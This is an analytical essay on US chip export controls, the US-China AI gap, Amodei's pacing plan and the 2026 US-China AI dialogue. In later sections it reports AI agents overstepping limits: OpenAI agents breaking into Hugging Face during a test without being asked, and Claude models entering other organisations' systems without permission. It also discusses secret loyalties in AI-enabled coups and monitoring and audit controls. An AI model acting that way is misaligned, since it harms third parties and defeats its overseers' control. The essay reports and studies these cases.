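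The measured gap between Chinese and American models can depend on the test, even for a single model. On its release in July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated this as the end of the American advantage. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model far behind at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In another test of 41 tasks, it never ran its own code on the target, while the best models did so in 20 tasks on average.

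Newspapers often give the gap as a percentage instead. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gives about 3%. These percentages are a poor measure of how much time separates the two countries' models. Two models that both score close to the maximum on a test can be a few points apart even when one would do far better at harder work.

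Recent estimates that measure the gap in months mostly fall between four and eight, so it hasn't clearly grown after four years of controls. This doesn't prove the controls failed. Chhabra asks where China would be without them, which nobody can observe. Executives at leading Chinese laboratories say a shortage of compute holds them back, which suggests the controls have some effect. All these tests cover only models that outsiders can use, and American companies may have better ones they haven't released.

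For the first step, the record so far supports a lead well short of the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for. Even the pessimistic outlook for China in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) is a gap of up to nine months, which is within the range Epoch AI has already recorded.

### Why so much compute buys so little lead

The Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 147 for Grok 4 and 150 for GPT-5, although Grok 4 used roughly 120 times as much training compute as Kimi. Better training methods partly explain how Kimi came so close, but Chinese companies have also had three ways around the American controls.

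The first is smuggling. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic, citing government and press reports, says DeepSeek trained a recent model on American chips that companies can't legally sell to China.

Renting is simpler and was often legal. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how the Chinese company iFlytek rented access to Nvidia chips soon after the first controls. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance now train their main models on American chips in Southeast Asia. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access a "path of least resistance" for companies that can't import the chips.

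The third is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers and so avoids much of the expensive research behind the stronger one. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories use thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this. In summer 2026 the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling one of Anthropic's models, The Decoder reported. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web.

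Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in July talks with the United States. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason for the narrower gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The Chinese officials are right that distillation is common, and it isn't in itself illegal, but their defense doesn't address the charge that companies broke American developers' terms of use and faked accounts to do it.

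According to The Decoder, Kimi K3's poor results at hacking lend some support to the accusation. One possible reason is that public American models refuse many hacking requests, so a developer would have trouble copying that skill from their answers. The results are weak evidence, though, because Moonshot may have used less of its limited compute to train the model for hacking.

Better algorithms also let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. *The Closing Window*, an August 2026 paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a rival has one eleventh of the leader's compute but learns every new method immediately. It can match today's best model once algorithms are 11 times more efficient, which takes about 26 months at the slow rate and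 7 months at the fast one, or less if the rival also gets more chips. An elevenfold advantage in compute could produce a lead of only a few months, even without smuggling or distillation.

American officials can act against smuggling, renting and distillation, but they can't easily stop ideas from spreading. If China's position depends mostly on the first three, the new measures could widen the gap considerably. Some evidence for this comes from The Business Times, which reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it loses all access to American chips abroad.

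Measuring the lead in months also leaves out some of the benefits of compute. If two countries had equally good models, the one with 11 times the compute could run 11 times as many copies to write software or find security flaws. Anthropic argues that this advantage will compound as AI takes over more AI research, because a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms. That's plausible, and it would matter a great deal if takeoff resembled Bostrom's curves, but the figures up to December 2026 don't yet show the gap widening.

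### Does China respond by making its own chips?

The most common objection to the controls is that they speed up the industry they are meant to slow. A Chinese company that can buy Nvidia's chips has little reason to buy weaker ones from Huawei. If the American government blocks the purchase, the company spends its money on Huawei's chips and its engineers' time on making them work. The Cairo Review cites Huawei's effort to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China, and DeepSeek's strong models, as signs of how hard it is to slow Chinese companies.

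Defenders of the controls answer that Beijing wanted to make its own chips anyway. Anthropic notes that China launched its main industrial plan, Made in China 2025, and a state chip fund years before the controls. Chhabra adds that the Chinese government accepts dependence on foreign technology only until it has a replacement. If they're right, selling chips to China would help its AI companies now without making Beijing give up its plans.

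This shows that China would have tried to replace American chips in any case, but the controls may still have affected how hard it tried. The fall in Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's doesn't settle the question either. If Nvidia tripled its production while Huawei increased its own by half, Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's would halve even though Huawei was making more chips.

People's views on the export controls depend partly on when they expect AI to become decisive. Someone who expects it by 2028 can accept a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s in exchange for a lead now, but anyone who expects slower change should worry that the United States is giving up a lasting source of influence for a lead of a few months.

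### Retaliation with minerals and AI technology

China can also withhold materials that the United States needs. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, one day after the United States issued new chip controls. In spring 2025 it restricted exports of several rare earths, which are metals used in magnets, motors and electronics, though it was also responding to Trump's tariffs. The Cairo Review predicted that these restrictions would halt some car production and force Western countries to build new supply chains.

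The clearest test came that autumn, when the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. Ten days later, China announced much broader controls on rare earths. At the end of October, Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to suspend both measures for a year. China had made the United States suspend an export control by threatening a supply that American factories couldn't quickly replace. The main chip controls remained in place, and the United States extended them to remote access a year later.

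On 16 October 2026, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne, the draft covers technologies for models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and the commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

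The draft looks like much weaker retaliation than the rare earth controls, because the United States can build better models itself. It might hurt companies elsewhere that hoped to run new Chinese models on their own computers. It could also make Chinese progress harder for outsiders to follow, and so make a sudden advance more likely to surprise American officials.

### A slower rival is not necessarily a safer one

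Slowing China can make the world safer even if China doesn't change how it builds AI. AISI points out that because open-weight models lag behind closed ones, people can see in advance which capabilities will soon be available without safeguards. When Anthropic has a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws, companies have a few months to fix those flaws before anyone can download a similar model. The controls help the weak version of primacy in this way, as long as people use the time.

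The strong version also needs China to accept safety rules, and the chip controls are not known to have achieved this. They are not really tied to safety practices. Under the November 2026 rule, whether a supplier needs a licence depends on where the customer has its headquarters and how much computing power it rents, so a Chinese laboratory that copied every American safety practice would still need its supplier to get one. Like sanctions that stay in place after a government complies, the rule gives Chinese laboratories no reason to adopt those practices.

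The controls haven't stopped Chinese models from keeping weak safeguards, though they may not have caused the weakness. Anthropic cites an independent test from April 2026 in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was far less likely than American models to refuse requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Three months later, Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the British and American tests.

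China has taken some safety steps of its own. In Paris in February 2025, it presented a network of safety organisations that works on testing models, and its commerce ministry lists preventing misuse as one aim of the October 2026 draft. Nothing suggests that a chip shortage led to either step. The Cairo Review argues that the controls have blocked international cooperation on safety. It is probably right that the controls increase distrust, but it doesn't identify an agreement that China would have signed without them.

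The closest example of chip access securing better conduct comes from the United Arab Emirates, an American partner. The Emirati AI company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment to keep its access to American technology. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, the two companies signed a binding agreement on secure and responsible AI, with assurances to the American and Emirati governments. The United States had leverage because the Emiratis wanted the relationship to continue, as Taiwan and South Korea did in the 1970s.

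The United States could offer China chips in return for inspections, much as it once attached conditions to nuclear reactors and fuel. China would need to believe that the chips would keep coming, which would be hard after the US government banned sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July.

### How the lever could weaken

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks what governments would need if they later decided to halt or slow dangerous AI. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. He considers a plan in which states would ban training above a certain amount of compute, move most AI chips into monitored data centres and let rivals check that they are complying. The plan works only if governments can find the chips and dangerous models still need many of them.

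He describes several ways in which either condition could fail:

- **Chips spread too widely.** Smuggled chips leave no reliable records, and even legal sales to many small buyers make the total harder to track.
- **Training spreads out.** Developers are learning to train one model across distant sites, so a forbidden project could use many small clusters.
- **Algorithms improve.** A limit that is strict today becomes generous as developers need fewer chips for the same result.
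- **Someone trains a dangerous model.** The best open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and a few chips can run a model that took thousands to train. No state can prove to another that it has deleted every copy.

The November 2026 rule shows how quickly a limit can become ineffective. If a model takes 10,000 H100s to train now, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then in a little over two years the same model would need only the 760 or so that the rule allows. At the fastest rate Barnett cites, this would happen in about eight months. The government would have to keep lowering the limit, which would bring more and more ordinary customers under the rule.

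Barnett considers most of these changes difficult or almost impossible to reverse, and doesn't think anyone can tell in advance when it will be too late, so he wants governments to act early. He recommends keeping advanced chipmaking concentrated, partly through export controls on the equipment, and building chips that report their location. Unlike primacy, these controls would be meant to preserve the option of an agreement in which the United States also accepts limits.

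The two purposes can conflict. Barnett would rather have small buyers rent computing power than own chips, since rented chips stay in large data centres that governments can find. The new American rule makes renting harder for Chinese companies. Alibaba's rented chips in Southeast Asia help it compete, but the United States can locate them and press the operator to switch them off. If Alibaba replaces them with Huawei chips at home, it will probably have less compute for a while, but the United States will know less about that compute and have no way to cut it off.

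## How the United States has used its lead in 2026

In May 2026, Anthropic asked the US government to tighten chip controls to extend the American lead. Four months later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed using part of that lead to slow down. The American and Chinese governments' responses test the third and fourth steps of the primacy argument more directly than a model or a game can.

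### A plan to slow down and stay ahead

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing AI development. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is that in July, during a hacking test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

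His answer is pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. The plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, roughly the access its employees have. The evaluators check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for the others.
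2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked. Some of this would need government support, since competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance. The United States keeps its chip controls in the meantime.

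Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous AI from them. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these behaviors directly. He believes an extra year or two before AI becomes critically powerful would greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei says a coordinated slowdown wouldn't end the American lead, but most recent estimates put that lead at only four to eight months. If American companies delayed by a year or more, they would fall behind unless China slowed down too or the chip controls lengthened the lead far beyond anything measured so far. The plan therefore depends heavily on global coordination, the step Americans control least.

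*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

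Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic was trying to shape the rules to its own advantage. The suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can pay for audits more easily than a small one, and a slowdown that preserves everyone's position benefits whoever is ahead. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, at a possible valuation of more than $2 trillion. But a speed limit would restrict the most advanced companies first, including Anthropic.

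### What six companies promised the White House

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's preferred term for AI). The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

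- The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave during training and use. It looks for risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, and makes sure its models don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
- An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
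- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord says laws might eventually make sense, but it creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and thought AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks treated the work as finished, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

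The audits could be useful, because outsiders may notice dangers that a company has missed or would rather ignore. Their main weakness is that each company designs the controls that the auditors test, so it could set itself an easy standard and meet it. A failed audit also wouldn't stop anyone from training a model.

The accord only weakly supports the third step of the primacy argument. The leading country's government got its main AI companies to accept outside checks, but the accord doesn't limit how fast they advance, so it uses up hardly any of the lead.

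### How much of the lead would safety cost?

House Speaker Mike Johnson and other officials responded to calls for a slowdown by warning that a moratorium would lose America's edge to China. Amodei hadn't asked for a moratorium, but the slowdown of a year or two that he would like could also lose that edge if China carried on. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

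These officials are using the lead as a reason not to slow down, because they think care might endanger it. Advocates of primacy argue instead that being ahead lets a state be careful. They could say that the lead is still too short and that American leaders would behave differently if they were two years ahead. That might be true, but officials who say this should also say how long a lead would be enough, since otherwise they could call any lead too short to allow for more care.

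Two writers think officials exaggerate the cost of safety. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (August 2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, criticises what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country becomes safer by dropping AI rules in order to win. Governments that believe this expect a lasting lead, faster innovation and better security. Abiri doubts all three:

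- AI capabilities spread so quickly that the lead disappears within months, while the country may go without safeguards for much longer.
- Clear rules can help companies, because they know what they will be liable for.
- Without rules, dangerous tools reach criminals and hostile states sooner.

Each government then points to the other's lack of rules as a reason to have none, and both end up less safe. Abiri thinks this way of talking persists because it serves technology companies and gives politicians a simple story. His first point is his strongest, and the measured gap supports it. His second is less certain, since a badly written rule can slow a company down.

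The blogger Scott Alexander reached a similar conclusion in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), but for nearly the opposite reason. He thinks the American advantage is so large that safety rules would barely reduce it, whereas Abiri thinks the lead is too fleeting to be worth the sacrifice. Alexander isn't neutral either, since he helped write the *AI 2027* scenario and favours such rules.

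Simple arithmetic supports Alexander for rules like audits and published safety plans. Suppose they took 2% of an American developer's compute. If better algorithms make compute three times as productive each year, the slowest rate in the estimates Barnett cites, the developer would make up the loss in about a week. Slowing development itself is much more expensive:

| Measure | Cost to the American lead if China doesn't slow down |
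|---|---|
| Rules that take 2% of compute | About a week |
| One wait of 60 to 90 days | Two to three months |
| An extra year or two | More than the whole lead |

The second figure is probably a little high. Chinese developers advance partly by copying American models and methods, so they would have less to copy while the Americans waited. But three or four such waits with no response from China would use up most or all of the lead.

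Johnson's warning has some force against a long slowdown by the United States alone, but almost none against audits or testing. Politicians who use it against both fail to distinguish a delay of years from a delay of days.

### How the plan looks from Beijing

To Beijing, Amodei's plan looks a lot like containment. American companies and their allies would slow down together, China would remain short of chips, and the United States would seek an agreement with it while still ahead. A Chinese official who thought the real purpose was to keep China behind could point to Amodei's promise that pacing would preserve the American lead.

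China's foreign ministry has objected to a related policy, an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. When a reporter asked about the agreement in November, ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied that AI belongs to all humanity and that countries should not divide it by ideology or form closed, exclusive groups (Zeng, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, China News Service).

Chinese companies would profit from open markets and unrestricted chips, so this principle suits China's interests. China had also proposed export controls on 23 of its own AI technologies a month earlier. Even if Mao's objection is self-serving, it is a problem for Amodei's plan, because the third step needs China's agreement and the second is likely to make China more suspicious.

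The Chinese government has not refused to discuss safety. In the commentary *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, suggested three topics for the session planned for November. The two countries could define what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They could decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if a government fails to report one. They could also place AI within their broader relations, with China participating fully and other countries also being heard.

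The second topic is demanding because a government that had to report every serious loss of control would reveal a lot about its most advanced systems. The account is not an official government statement, but it cites people on the Chinese side of the negotiations, who said that the September talks had been short of time and that both sides wanted to discuss specifics in November.

### A dialogue and an incident channel

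American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September, shortly before Xi Jinping visited Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". China's commerce ministry described them as the two sides' first dialogue on AI.

After the summit, the U.S. and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese government calls it the "AI Dialogue". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, that the summit ended without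 a formal AI agreement.

The channel could be valuable in an emergency. If an AI system escaped from an American laboratory and started attacking Chinese networks, Chinese officials might think the United States had ordered the attack. A quick and honest warning could stop them from retaliating. But a government that gave such a warning would be admitting that it had lost control, and might reveal what its best model could do, so either side could be tempted to wait until it knew more.

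Many practical questions were still open in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The American government would also have to learn of an incident before it could warn China, and the White House accord doesn't legally require companies to report one.

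Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep humans in command. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed the next session as due that month. In it, Abiri proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. By early December, neither government appears to have announced that the session had taken place or published a common standard.

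Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The scope is unclear because, in the interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major" actions and operations. Xinhua's account of the meeting, which Xiong (2026) edited for Guangming Online as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, doesn't mention a military agreement. It quotes Xi only on guarding against security risks and keeping AI under human control.

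Even a clear promise of this kind would be hard to check. A human with ten seconds to approve a target chosen by a machine is involved, but may not be deciding anything. Still, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, and extending that principle to other military decisions would be progress if both sides meant it.

On the same day, Trump told the other leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But Xinhua reports that he also asked Xi for more cooperation on AI, farm products and energy. He seems willing to exchange information with China, but not to accept common limits on American companies.

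This is the clearest evidence from 2026 on the strong version of primacy, and it mostly shows what the United States didn't attempt. Nothing made public suggests that it asked China to stop or slow its most advanced AI work. China therefore had no such limit to accept or refuse, and the fourth step remains untested. The two countries did agree on measures that applied to both and required little of either. They were only a few months apart at the time, so agreements this modest don't require a long lead.

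The United States also had issues other than AI to negotiate. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump raised Iran, the Strait of Hormuz and the trade balance, and planned to ask Xi to "do more for our farmers". When a president seeks concessions on soybeans, China can offer those instead of concessions on AI.

### Threatening China to get an equal deal

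The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib think a real agreement on pacing will take more pressure and a better offer. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), they start from the premise that China won't accept a deal that makes it permanently second. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling", or restricting what China gets from trade, to reach a mutual deal.

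An example with invented numbers shows why the proposal has both parts. Suppose the Chinese government values its options like this:

| Option | Value to China |
|---|---|
| Keep racing as now | 40 |
| An equal pacing deal | 35 |
| Keep racing while the United States throttles trade | 25 |
| A pacing deal that keeps China second for good | 20 |

Without a threat, China keeps racing, because racing is worth 40 to it, more than either deal. If China believes the threat, racing is worth only 25, so it prefers the equal deal but still refuses permanent second place, which is worth 20. If second place were worth 30, the threat would be enough to make China accept it. The argument for an equal deal therefore depends on how much China dislikes being behind.

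The premise is plausible, since Stalin refused permanent inferiority in atomic weapons and Japan eventually demanded equality at sea with the United States and Britain. If Goldstein and Salib are right, the United States can't both keep its primacy and get the agreement. It would use its lead once, to bargain for the agreement, and then give much of it up. Amodei wants to keep the chip controls while negotiating, which fits their argument only if he would eventually relax them.

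The threat has three weaknesses. First, the United States already restricts chips whatever China does about safety, so China may doubt that complying would bring lasting relief.

Second, the United States may have fewer chip sales to cut off than it once did. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200 chips they are allowed to buy, because China is trying to build its own. He thinks China is many years behind, which would make an offer of better chips more tempting, but a government set on independence may still refuse them.

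China can retaliate by restricting its own exports. Its controls on rare earths led the United States to suspend an expansion of its trade blacklist in 2025. A trade war would hurt both countries, and a US president worried about farmers and prices might give way first. The two governments extended their trade truce only until 10 January 2027, and new US restrictions would probably end it.

Even with these problems, the proposal is more realistic than an order to close Chinese laboratories. China would give up speed, which it could regain if the deal collapsed, and American companies would slow down too. The threat also concerns trade, where each side can hurt the other without risking a nuclear war.

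### When the leader's own AI misbehaves

The incident that alarmed Amodei also weakens the case for primacy, which assumes that the leading state controls the systems that give it power. If OpenAI's agents will attack a company without being told to, a lead might only mean that the most dangerous accidents happen in the United States first.

Other companies have had this problem too. Mascellino reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta has disclosed a testing incident. Basu notes that on the day of the White House accord, the New York Times reported that people inside OpenAI had raised safety concerns months before the first break-ins, and that executives had dismissed them. These American companies had a lead over China and still didn't take enough care, probably because each was mainly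 worried about the others.

Defenders of the strategy have two good replies. They argue that a careless rival would have the same accidents and might hide them, whereas the American companies disclosed theirs and the Hugging Face case led to an outside investigation by METR. They add that early accidents with fairly weak systems give people a chance to learn. Amodei compares today's models to a gold mine of insight into how AI goes wrong, and he wants the extra time so that researchers can use it.

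Both replies support keeping a lead only if the leader slows down after a warning. In 2026 the warning led the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to call for a slowdown, but the accord that followed didn't limit the speed of development. Bessent described the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that are being used in cyberattacks. A lead may well help against such attacks, since better models can find and fix flaws sooner, but it doesn't protect against an American model that its developer can't control.

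### Who would restrain the leader?

The other objection applies even if the leader controls its AI perfectly. With no rival strong enough to check them, the people who hold that power may abuse it at home or abroad.

A leader who wants to seize power at home has always needed soldiers, police and officials to obey. AI systems could do much of that work and would not refuse or resign. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. A government could replace people with AI systems loyal to one leader, somebody could build secret loyalties into systems that others trust, or a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself. A secret national project would involve something close to the third. They suggest auditing models for hidden loyalties and giving several institutions access to the best systems.

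Advocates of American primacy usually answer that a Chinese lead would be worse. American courts, elections and newspapers still limit what a president can do, and Trump's party lost heavily in the November 2026 midterm elections. This is a serious argument for preferring an American lead to a Chinese one, but a weaker argument for an overwhelming American lead, since a balance between the two countries is also possible. The argument also holds only if these institutions would survive a technology that could let a president rely much less on other people's cooperation.

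The White House accord would help only a little. Its evaluators and board committees watch what a company's models do and might discover a secret loyalty if they looked for one, but they don't oversee how the government uses the models it buys.

Foreigners have even fewer protections, because they can't vote in American elections and American courts rarely restrain a president's foreign policy. A state strong enough to make China accept safety rules could also dictate China's trade policy or its position on Taiwan. Advocates of primacy can point out that the United States didn't use its atomic monopoly to conquer anyone. But Chinese leaders have watched it leave the nuclear agreement with Iran and later bomb the country, and they can't ensure that a future president would be more restrained.

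Dividing control of the most powerful AI among several companies, Congress and allied governments would make abuse harder. It would also make it harder for a president to use that AI suddenly against a rival, which the strong version of primacy may require. The weak version doesn't require this, so dividing control wouldn't conflict with it.
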